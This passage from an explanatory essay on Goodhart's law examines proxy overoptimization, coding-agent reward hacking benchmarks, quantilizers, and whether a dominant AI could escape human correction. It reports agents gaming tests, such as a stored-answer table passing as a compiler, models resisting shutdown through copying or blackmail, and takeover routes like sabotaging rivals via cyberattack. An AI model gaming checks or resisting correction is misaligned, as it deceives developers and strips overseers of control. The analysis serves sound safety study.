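| 1,000,000,000 | 4.44 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 5.16 | −0.17 |

Searching a million options here does less good than searching a hundred, unlike in the earlier example with normal errors. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Their data stop there, so the lower rows are extrapolation.

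### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues conclude, largely by elimination, that extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the fall in the gold score. Regressional Goodhart with normal, independent noise would slow the score's rise but not reverse it. They expect causal Goodhart to look much the same in their data. They rule out adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

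The remaining possibility is that optimization pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will learn to reward length, and optimization will keep lengthening answers after extra length has stopped helping. On this reading, $\beta$ mostly measures extremal Goodhart, while regressional Goodhart is reflected in how far $\alpha$ falls below the slope of the proxy score. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness.

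The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out heavy-tailed errors, which also make the goal rise and then fall in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in two other reward models, which makes heavy tails less likely for these proxies but doesn't rule them out.

Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on KL divergence, a common remedy. It only had the effect of stopping earlier and didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given distance. Another common remedy is to collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy during optimization. Splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds this way should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score if the coefficients stay the same in every round. This would offset some of the loss from extremal Goodhart but none of the regressional loss. They derived this result from their formula and did not test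 it.

How much optimization a proxy can support also depends on how much feedback went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

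where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the optimizer may use. Once $K$ is well above $\log M$, more optimization has nothing left to gain, and only more feedback helps. It helps very slowly. Doubling the gain means raising $M$ to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Their derivation assumes that the true scores of different answers are independent. A similar assumption weakened the information bound of Marklund and colleagues. The formula nevertheless explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with real language models. This result supports the idea that feedback limits how much optimization can help, but such a limit doesn't imply that further optimization does harm.

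### A geometric explanation

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall without relying on noise. They study Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent chooses an action, and that action and the current state determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state.

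One can describe an agent's behaviour by listing how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers on the list. If each list is a point, the possible behaviours fill a region with flat walls, and each reward function sets the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The angle between the directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two disagree.

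Suppose a proxy rewards a walker in a fenced field for every metre north, but the goal is to get as far as possible to the east-north-east, 67.5 degrees from north. At first the walker heads straight north, and each metre gains 0.38 metres in the goal's direction. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs from south-east to north-west. The only way to get further north is to follow the fence north-west, and each metre of that loses 0.38 metres in the goal's direction. The proxy and the goal are the same as before, but the fence has changed the walker's direction. Neth's example of happiness and beauty has a similar structure, with the budget as the fence.

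When an agent reaches a boundary and has to change direction, its performance on the true goal doesn't always fall, because the new direction may still suit that goal. But a strongly optimized agent reaches one boundary after another, and each change of direction could make performance fall. This is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the goal is small.

To test how often optimizing a proxy lowers the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues generated thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second random one. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on which worlds and proxies they sampled, and it counts small drops as well as large ones, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. But the experiments do show that a proxy can fail in examples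 that nobody designed to make it fail.

A developer can also use the geometry to decide when to stop. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most $\theta$, and the proxy is scaled so that moving straight in its direction gains 1 per unit of movement. The developer should stop as soon as the proxy gains less than $\sin\theta$ per unit. The walker gains 1 per metre going north and 0.71 per metre going north-west along the fence. If $\theta$ is 67.5 degrees, the threshold is 0.92, so the walker should stop at the fence. If $\theta$ is 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.64 and the walker can safely go on, because walking north-west would not set back any goal within 40 degrees of north.

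In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The rule guards against the worst goal that $\theta$ allows, and the actual goal is usually more favorable. If the walker's goal had been to the west-north-west, also 67.5 degrees from north, following the fence would have helped, but the rule would still have stopped the walker. The rule also needs a reliable estimate of $\theta$. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, stopping early may protect no better than optimizing without limit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by checking the proxy against a more expensive measure, such as expert judgement, so the developer still needs some access to the goal.

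### Current coding agents

People increasingly ask AI agents to write whole programs, which are often too long for anyone to read. These programs are usually judged by whether they pass their tests, so passing the tests becomes a proxy for working correctly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading this proxy can be. Its 30 tasks ranged from a small program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as a real user would. The specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so a correct program would pass both sets.

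Agents of every strength scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more search steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings widened it.

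In one particularly clear case of over-optimization, OpenAI's agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It first produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table that matched each test program to a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected for the visible score, so it selected the table over the compiler.

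Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps between the visible and hidden scores came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. The visible score overstated how well these programs worked, but that alone doesn't show that optimizing it made them worse. A gap can widen while the hidden score improves, as long as the visible score improves faster. Much of what Zhao and colleagues call reward hacking may therefore be closer to a disappointing result than to harm caused by optimization.

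Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build models that predict values in a table of data, and planted an optional shortcut in each task. In one task, rows came from several sources, each with its own fixed offset. An agent could either learn the real pattern or look up the offsets of sources that also appeared in the public test. The lookup raised the public score but was useless on a hidden test with new sources.

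Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, though Kimi's figure is low partly because it often ran no experiments. In half of the runs, the only instruction was to improve the public score, so some of the agents classified as hacking were arguably doing what they were told. But the rate was only slightly lower when the prompt explicitly warned against such shortcuts, at 54.0% compared with 60.2%. Ignorance doesn't explain the result either, because for six of the seven agents, the transcripts of at least 88% of the hacked runs showed some awareness of the problem.

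### Whether stronger models exploit proxies more

The evidence that reward hacking gets worse as models become smarter is mixed, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), offers a theory of why it would.

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in models that do better on a standard test of general knowledge. But *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking in its training environment appeared only above a certain model size.

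*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

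Training seems to affect whether a model cheats at least as much as ability does. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models long tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as a stray file that contained the answers. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% of the tasks and cheated in 11.8% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% and never cheated. Of two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training, the one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9% of runs, and the other in 0.6%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

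Claude models do best in Thaman's benchmark and worst in Prasad and colleagues' benchmark. The two benchmarks tested different model versions and also defined cheating differently. Thaman mostly counted tampering, skipped steps and peeking at files, whereas Prasad and colleagues counted the use of a misleading pattern in data that the agent was supposed to analyse. A model may have learned to avoid the first kind of cheating and not the second. Because of differences like these, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons across models. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, also lists conflicting findings on reward hacking and over-optimization, and notes that most such comparisons cover only two to five model sizes.

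Thaman's results suggest one way to reconcile some of the findings. When he made the honest route harder and left the opportunities to cheat unchanged, the cheating rate didn't fall for any of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. If agents cheat when honest work is hard relative to the shortcut, a stronger model will cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it finds more of them easy, but it may cheat just as much once people give it harder work. An AI's record on tasks it finds easy would then be weak evidence of how it would handle the most ambitious ones.

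### From these experiments to an unopposed AI

The experiments give good evidence that proxies can diverge from goals under optimization, in ordinary systems as well as in constructed examples. They give much less evidence about how bad the result would be for a far more powerful AI. Gao's language model could only write answers, Karwowski's agents acted in tiny artificial worlds, and a fake compiler wastes little more than the experimenter's computing time. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, these systems could not push anything important very far towards its minimum. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate a proxy.

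The researchers also always had a better measure to check the proxy against, whether a gold model, the true reward or a hidden set of tests. Without such a measure, the fake compiler would have looked like the best program of the run. The researchers could also stop the experiment at any time. A developer who sees the gold score fall can go back to the version that scored highest on it, but that doesn't help if the AI has already done something irreversible or won't let anyone replace it.

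Most of the remedies that worked required people to control what the AI could do. Thaman reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs with measures such as protecting the grading files and checking each step. Zhong and colleagues almost eliminated successful cheating by hiding the tests. If an AI with no rivals resisted such limits, nobody could impose them.

Zhong and colleagues also tried a remedy that relied less on control. They left the agents able to cheat but told them they could stop and flag a faulty task for a human. On one set of tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less. An unopposed AI could in principle share GPT-5's disposition to hand a problem back, but none of these experiments tested whether that disposition would last once people could no longer enforce it.

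## What changes when an AI has no rivals

A singleton can dominate the world without maximizing anything. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, whose aims can change at every election, and a moral code that people enforce on one another. He also allows for a singleton that strictly limits itself, for instance to enforcing certain international rules. None of these has to push a proxy to its extreme. The claim about Goodhart failure is much more specific, because it requires a single AI that maximizes a fixed objective.

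Suppose a city has only one fire brigade, and nobody can overrule it. The city will look much like any other if the brigade's job is to put out the fires that people report. But a brigade told to make the number of fires as low as possible may ban cooking, demolish the wooden houses and eventually move everyone out. Its lack of rivals is dangerous only when it is maximizing something.

### What the absence of rivals removes

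Nobody can keep resources from an unopposed AI, so people keep their property only as long as the AI chooses to respect it. In Neth's example, an AI maximizes happiness and ignores beauty. If someone else owns the beauty and can defend it at its starting level of 3, the AI can raise happiness only to 3.58. The total is then 6.58, very close to the best possible total of 6.64. If nobody can defend the beauty, the AI uses it all up and the total falls to 4.25. The owner can prevent most of this loss by refusing to give up what she has, even if she doesn't know that the AI's objective is flawed.

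More generally, Neth argues that an AI may be unable to push everything its objective omits to the minimum if other agents or unrelated events also change the world. He thinks relying on this would be unwise, because these changes could also push the world into conditions where the proxy no longer works.

Physics and engineering still limit an AI that has no rivals. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, argue that predictions of nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft often rest only on AI models becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard such things are to build (summarized in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

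Nobody can force an unopposed AI to accept correction, either. It might accept correction voluntarily, but Maier and colleagues argue that a strongly optimized agent would tend to resist. If people switch the AI off or give it a new objective, it will score worse on the old one, so optimization favours plans that prevent this. Self-preservation and acquiring resources are convergent instrumental goals, meaning sub-goals that help with a wide range of final goals. Maier and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which AI models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Neth cautions that it is unclear how much of the resistance to shutdown in current models is role-play.

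Before anyone can correct an AI, someone has to notice that its objective is wrong. A dominant AI could make this harder without hiding anything. Maier and colleagues describe how a system can change the environment it learns from, as when a recommender system's suggestions change what its users like. This effect grows with the system's power to change its surroundings. If one AI ran every school, newspaper and workplace, it would shape the opinions people used to judge it.

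People also lose the chance to learn from a failure and try again. In 2015, nobody could have written down a reliable method for making GPT-4 behave well. Developers found methods that worked reasonably well by testing them on earlier models and fixing what went wrong. Suppose each attempt at an objective has an independent 30% chance of containing a disastrous flaw. If people can replace a failed AI, the chance that five attempts in a row fail is about 0.2%. If the first AI becomes unopposed, the chance that people are stuck with a disastrous objective is 30%. The real difference is probably smaller, because developers who use similar methods tend to repeat one another's mistakes, and because a failed AI can do lasting harm before anyone replaces it.

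The lack of rival claims on resources supports the premise that the AI can reach extremes. The lack of outside correction and of second chances supports the premise that nothing outside the AI would stop it. The AI's reason to go to extremes has to come from its objective and the way it makes decisions, not from these conditions.

### How one AI could become unopposed

The usual argument that a single AI could become dominant begins with a small lead. An AI that is good at AI research improves itself, the improved version is even better at AI research, and the process repeats. The AI gets so far ahead that it can disable all its competitors before they catch up. Bostrom calls a lead that large a *decisive strategic advantage*.

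Whether self-improvement can turn a small lead into a decisive one depends on how fast it compounds. Suppose every AI's capability doubles every $T$ months. A leader that is $L$ months ahead of a competitor is then $2^{L/T}$ times as capable. The table shows this ratio for a three-month lead.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to the competitor's |
|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
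| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's stays the same however long the race lasts. The lead is decisive only if it is much longer than the doubling time.

Capability may not double at a steady rate, though. A more general model is

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C^{a},$$

where $C$ is an AI's capability, $r$ sets the pace, and $a$ describes the returns to self-improvement. Steady doubling corresponds to $a = 1$. If $a$ is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and the leader pulls further and further ahead. If $a$ is less than 1, the competitor gradually closes the gap in relative terms. With $a = \tfrac12$ and a start from almost nothing, an AI with a three-month lead is four times as capable as its competitor after six months, but only 1.3 times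 as capable after two years.

Nobody knows what $a$ would be for an AI that improves itself, but some indirect evidence suggests diminishing returns. Developers have to multiply the computing power they use to get each further reduction in a language model's prediction error. Algorithms have improved fairly steadily while the money and talent devoted to them have grown rapidly, so each improvement may be taking more effort than the last. This evidence is weak because it comes from human-led research and because a small reduction in prediction error can bring a large gain in ability.

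How long each round of improvement takes also matters. In early arguments for a sudden takeoff, an AI would think at the speed of a computer processor and double its capability within hours or even seconds. Today's large models are far slower, and training a successor seems to take three to six months. Building data centres and power stations can take years.

An AI could improve faster if it didn't have to train a successor. It might rewrite the software around its neural network, or learn new skills through practice as people do. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported little evidence that models learned through practice when they repeatedly played a complex board game, but it designed the test to detect when this changes.

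Even a far more intelligent AI would need to use its intelligence to gain control before its competitors caught up. Winning political power or buying up the world's computing power would probably take years. A cyberattack could be much faster. An AI that broke into a competitor's computers could delete its models, or introduce subtle errors that nobody would trace to an attack. How well this would work depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

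Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model's release. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws before the public could use it, so defenders had a head start. An attacker with the same head start could have exploited many vulnerabilities that nobody else knew about.

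Good security makes it more likely that several AIs will coexist. It would stop a misaligned AI from sabotaging its competitors, but it would also stop a well-aligned AI from sabotaging misaligned ones.

An AI might also come to dominate gradually, without ever having a decisive lead. More resources usually allow faster growth, so a small advantage can grow into a large one. Large companies and empires eventually suffer from internal conflict and poor communication, but copies of a single AI might largely avoid these problems. The main obstacle is that other AIs could see the danger and form a coalition. If the leader has 30% of all power and seven others have 10% each, the leader can defeat any one of them, but four together are stronger than it is. Players of multiplayer strategy games often gang up on the leader in this way. But the AIs would have to trust one another enough to do the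 same, and the leader could offer some of them a share of the gains for staying out.

These conditions make a single dominant AI look less likely than the simple argument suggests, particularly if competition is close. They don't rule one out, because nobody has measured the most important quantities, the returns to self-improvement and the time each round takes, in a system that improves itself without human help.

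### How long leads at the frontier have lasted

The gap between competitors is easier to measure. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for as long. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from the same data that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

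Many of these leads were also small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.3. Each score has an uncertainty range more than ten points wide, so the index can't reliably show which model was better.

Companies can lead for longer than their models do. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and each scored higher than the one before. Epoch AI found larger gaps between other groups of developers. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a maximum of 14, and the best models with openly available weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The leading American companies remain close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic,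 Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another.

A lead of seven weeks is shorter than the time it takes to train a new model, so a competitor would catch up before the leader could complete one round of improvement. But the size of the initial gap doesn't show how self-improvement would change it. A seven-week lead is a 1.2-fold advantage if capability doubles every six months, and a 128-fold advantage if it doubles every week. Short leads while humans did most of the research are therefore only modest evidence that leads would stay short once AIs did it.

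Public rankings may also miss models that companies keep to themselves or share with only a few customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI gave only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. A private lead in a skill like this could matter more for a decisive strategic advantage than a public lead on a general index.

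### Whether an unopposed AI would optimize without limit

An AI with the power to push its objective to the extreme might instead *satisfice*, which means accepting any plan whose expected score is above some threshold. In the hospital example, the AI might accept any treatment that removes at least 99% of the cancerous cells. It would then have no need to dissolve the patient in acid, because a laser would be good enough. But acid passes the threshold too, so the AI would still use it if that was the first acceptable plan it considered.

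An AI with a limited goal can still optimize without limit. Suppose an AI wants to make a trillion paperclips and no more, and maximizes the probability that it has made them. Once it has finished, it can raise that probability slightly by recounting them, and perhaps a bit more by getting rid of people who might interfere. A true satisficer would stop once it was, say, 99% sure it had made them.

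Forethought, a research organization, proposes a form of risk aversion in which each additional unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the last. Unlike satisficing, this is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Suppose an AI can get 95% of its highest possible score by cooperating with people. Trying to take over would get it 100% if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. This could restrain an AI whose rivals might defeat it, but it would restrain an unopposed AI less, because that AI would be much less likely to fail.

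Neth suggests a method he calls *chill optimization*, which leaves the restraint to people. They give the AI the best proxy they can construct and let it maximize that until things start getting worse. Then they stop it, look for a better proxy and try again. They need to know whether the goal is going up or down, but they don't have to measure it precisely. In the example that starts with three units each of happiness and beauty, people who stop the AI promptly keep most of the gain. If they don't notice that the total is falling until happiness is at 4 and beauty at 2, they gain nothing.

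Neth acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which way the goal is moving, because an AI's effects may take a long time to appear. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and people might then stop an AI that was helping.

The AI must also let people switch it off. Neth thinks ensuring this is arguably more tractable than finding the ideal proxy for every situation. That is plausible, but it helps little once an AI is unopposed, because people can no longer make it stop. Chill optimization would then work only if the developers, before losing control of the AI, had made it willing to stop, and if it stayed willing afterwards.

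### Quantilizers

Another approach is to build restraint into how an AI chooses its actions. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer starts with a range of actions that people trust, such as those a human might take in the same situation, each weighted by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of them at random according to the weights. With $q = 1$, it imitates people. As $q$ approaches 0, it behaves increasingly like a maximizer confined to the trusted range.

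Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted range. Ignoring ties at the boundary, the quantilizer takes the action with probability

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

So it never takes an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the trusted range would. If each action has some cost $c(a)$ that can't be negative, it follows that

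$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of picking an action from the trusted range.

Suppose that one in a million human actions causes a disaster, and that $q = 0.001$. The quantilizer will cause a disaster at most one time in a thousand. It will reach that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top thousandth. A maximizer that ranked one of those actions highest would choose it every time.

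The bound holds whatever is wrong with the objective, so developers don't need to know where the proxy fails, which is an advantage against extremal Goodhart. Taylor also shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

A quantilizer scores lower than an AI that always picks the highest-scoring action. If the scores of human actions follow a normal distribution, the top thousandth average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages 4.9. In the hospital example, a quantilizer based on past operations would not use acid, because no surgeon has ever done so. It also wouldn't use a laser unless someone added lasers to the trusted range. MIRI says that such agents reduce both the benefits and the risks of very capable AI.

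Marklund and colleagues contrast consequentialist objectives with *deontological* ones, which judge an AI's actions directly, as when developers train it to imitate people. A quantilizer combines the two by using imitation to limit the available actions and preferring those with better estimated results.

Best-of-$n$ selection, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiment, has a similar guarantee. An answer can be picked only if the language model writes it, and writing $n$ answers makes any particular answer at most $n$ times as likely to appear. If one answer in a million is disastrous, picking the best of a thousand produces a disaster at most one time in a thousand. Developers can therefore get something close to a quantilizer by sampling from a model they trust. It is less clear how to train an AI to choose this way by itself, and one participant in an online discussion at Forethought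 called this an open problem.

### Where the guarantee stops

The bound applies to a single choice, but an AI that runs anything important will make many. If each choice has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a thousand choices.

The problem is worse for disasters that take several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a human takes each one independently with a probability of one in a million. The human's chance of causing the disaster is one in $10^{18}$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ can make each action up to a thousand times more likely, so its chance of causing the disaster can be as high as one in $10^{9}$, a billion times the human's.

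The AI could avoid this by choosing once among complete plans. If it picks from the top thousandth of everything a person might do in a year, the original bound applies to the whole year. But it would do only about as well as the best of a thousand people, which may not be enough to justify using it.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to compute what the AI should do. However, it relies on the assumption that costs are independent, which would be a poor fit for a plan whose steps are harmful only in combination.

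A limited agent may also build an unlimited one. A satisficer might well do this, because creating a maximizer is a very effective way to get a score above the threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid the problem if handing decisions to a maximizer would be bizarre within its trusted range. That was easier to assume in 2015 than it is today, because many programmers now build and launch AI agents as part of their ordinary work, and an AI that imitated them would do so too.

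A quantilizer's safety also depends heavily on its trusted range. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers quantilizers that start from a uniform range, in which every option is equally likely. Suppose 90 of 100 options require the AI to keep control of some resource, and its objective ranks the options in random order. On average, nine of the ten highest-ranked options will require control, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ will pick one of these 90% of the time, as often as a maximizer would. Choosing at random among the best options therefore offers no protection by itself, and dangerous actions must also be rare in the trusted range.

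Probably no one could find such a range for an unopposed AI. Human actions seldom cause disasters partly because most people have little power and others can stop them. There is no record of what careful people do when they control everything and nobody can object. If one in 500 of their actions would be disastrous, the upper bound on the probability of a disaster for $q = 0.001$ is 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

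An unopposed AI could at least hold back without a competitor overtaking it. If its developers had made it a quantilizer, it would face less pressure to become a maximizer than an AI in a close race. Having no rivals therefore makes restraint easier for the AI, although it also makes restraint harder to enforce. Whether the AI would hold back depends on how it makes decisions, and the absence of rivals doesn't determine that.

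### A limit on optimization

Maier and colleagues propose limiting optimization while people are still in control. They first note that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because no finite network can represent every possible function, the training data is limited, and training stops before it finds the best network. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want, so the model never does exactly what they want.

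Nobody can tell in advance when optimization will make this gap harmful, or when the AI will be too capable to control, so they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Developers could apply it by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting a model's size or design so that it can't improve beyond a certain point.

The weakest step is the claim that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization. It relies on results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi about the tails of the goal and the error, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that these results hold only for specific families of distributions. They argue that the error probably doesn't have the light tail needed for a good outcome, because it can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. But many dimensions don't necessarily produce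 a heavy tail, since the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which has a very light tail. For the tail to be heavy, some of the errors would have to be very large or closely related. That may be true of a powerful AI's objective, but it needs evidence. The tails also aren't the only thing that matters, since even light-tailed errors can do serious harm if they are related to the goal in the wrong way.

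The formal argument also concerns optimization that selects among possible models during training, whereas an unopposed AI is dangerous because the finished model selects among possible actions. A model with less training will usually be worse at finding extreme actions, but someone could have it search through far more plans, so a limit on training alone might not be enough.

The argument also doesn't show where to set the limit on optimization. Nobody can be sure that a given limit is low enough without knowing the point at which optimization becomes harmful. A stricter limit would be safer but would give up more of the benefits.

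Still, a limit could be justified even if harm isn't the default. If an AI could become impossible to correct, even a 5% chance of a disastrous objective might be too high. The decision would then depend on how much the limit reduces that chance and what people would lose by adopting it.

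## How rivals could act as a brake

A designed limit on optimization works only if developers adopt it and set it low enough. Rivals might restrain an AI without anyone planning it, much as competitors, courts and voters restrain powerful people. In "Balance of power problems", the last section of his essay, Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem may be less about values and more about the balance of power. People with different values restrain one another, so nobody has had to find out how other people would act if they were superintelligent dictators.

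Carlsmith is responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who accuses people worried about AI risk of wanting too much control over the values that will shape the future. Hanson suggests that future humans will also have values different from ours. If different values were enough to make AIs intolerable, our descendants might be intolerable too.

Carlsmith emphasizes power, but he doesn't conclude that a world with many AIs would be safe, and he thinks the idea sometimes gives false comfort. How much comfort it should give depends on what rivals would do to an AI with a flawed objective. They might keep resources from it, notice and resist the harm it does, force it to compromise, or replace it when it fails.

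### Four kinds of restraint

A rival that owns things and defends them limits what an AI can reach, whatever the rival's intentions. A person who owned the beauty could do this in Neth's example. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that several AIs of similar power would each expand until they blocked one another.

Noticing and resisting harm requires more of a rival, which must be able to see the harm and care about it. An AI that wants only staples has no reason to stop another AI from poisoning a river, unless its own factory uses the water. Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals and sociopaths, who make up a noticeable share of the population but don't usually destroy a society that keeps them under control. He argues that other AIs could contain a rogue AI and eventually shut it down if enough of them were aligned with people and attacking were no easier than defending.

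Bargaining could keep an AI from taking its objective to an extreme, even if its rivals care nothing for people. AIs that can't defeat one another may prefer a deal to a long stalemate. Millidge thinks the obvious deal would be to cooperate and share the universe in proportion to each AI's power on Earth. Each would get less of what it wants than it would as sole ruler, and the resulting world would reflect several objectives instead of one.

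If people can replace a failed AI, they have the second chances that an unopposed AI would take away. Millidge adds that later AIs would probably be better than the first, so they would soon overtake a badly designed one even if nobody repaired it. This helps only if someone notices the failure in time and the successors don't repeat it.

### A bargain between two flawed AIs

Extending Neth's example of happiness and beauty gives a rough idea of what rivals could be worth. (The extension is only an illustration and doesn't come from his paper.) Let $x$ be happiness, $y$ beauty and $z$ the supply of food. None of them can fall below 0, the goal is $x + y + z$, and the budget is

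$$2^x + 2^y + 2^z \le 21.$$

A single AI that maximizes happiness lowers beauty and food to 0, where each still uses one unit of the budget. It spends the other 19 units on happiness, which reaches $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$, so the total is also 4.25.

Now suppose there are two equally powerful AIs, one that wants only happiness and one that wants only beauty. They strike a Nash bargain, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If both would get nothing without a deal, the product is $xy$. Neither AI wants food, so they reduce it to 0 and divide the remaining 20 units equally. Happiness and beauty each reach $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$.

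| Who decides | Happiness | Beauty | Food | Total (the goal) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One AI that wants happiness | 4.25 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Two equal AIs that bargain | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Someone who pursues the goal itself | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 8.42 |

Adding the second AI recovers more than half of the value that the single AI failed to deliver, even though the second AI's objective is just as narrow as the first's. The two proxies omit different parts of the goal, so together they cover more of it than either does alone, although neither AI's objective has moved closer to what people want.

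In this example, the AIs could reach the same outcome without negotiating. If each owned 10 of the 20 units and could defend them, each would spend its share on its own feature, and the total would again be 6.64. Bargaining helps when each AI owns things that the other could use better, or when the alternative to a deal is war.

The outcome of a bargain also depends on what each side could get without one. Suppose the AI that wants happiness could get 3 units of it alone, while the other AI would still get nothing alone. The Nash bargain then gives about 3.88 units of happiness and 2.41 of beauty, for a total of 6.29. The AI with the better fallback gets more of what it wants, and the total falls a little because the outcome is less balanced.

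### A feature that no AI wants

Food falls to 0 whether there is one AI or two. A result of 6.64 is much better than 4.25 under the formula, but no amount of beauty makes up for starvation. A second AI doesn't save people if both AIs ignore a feature that people need to live.

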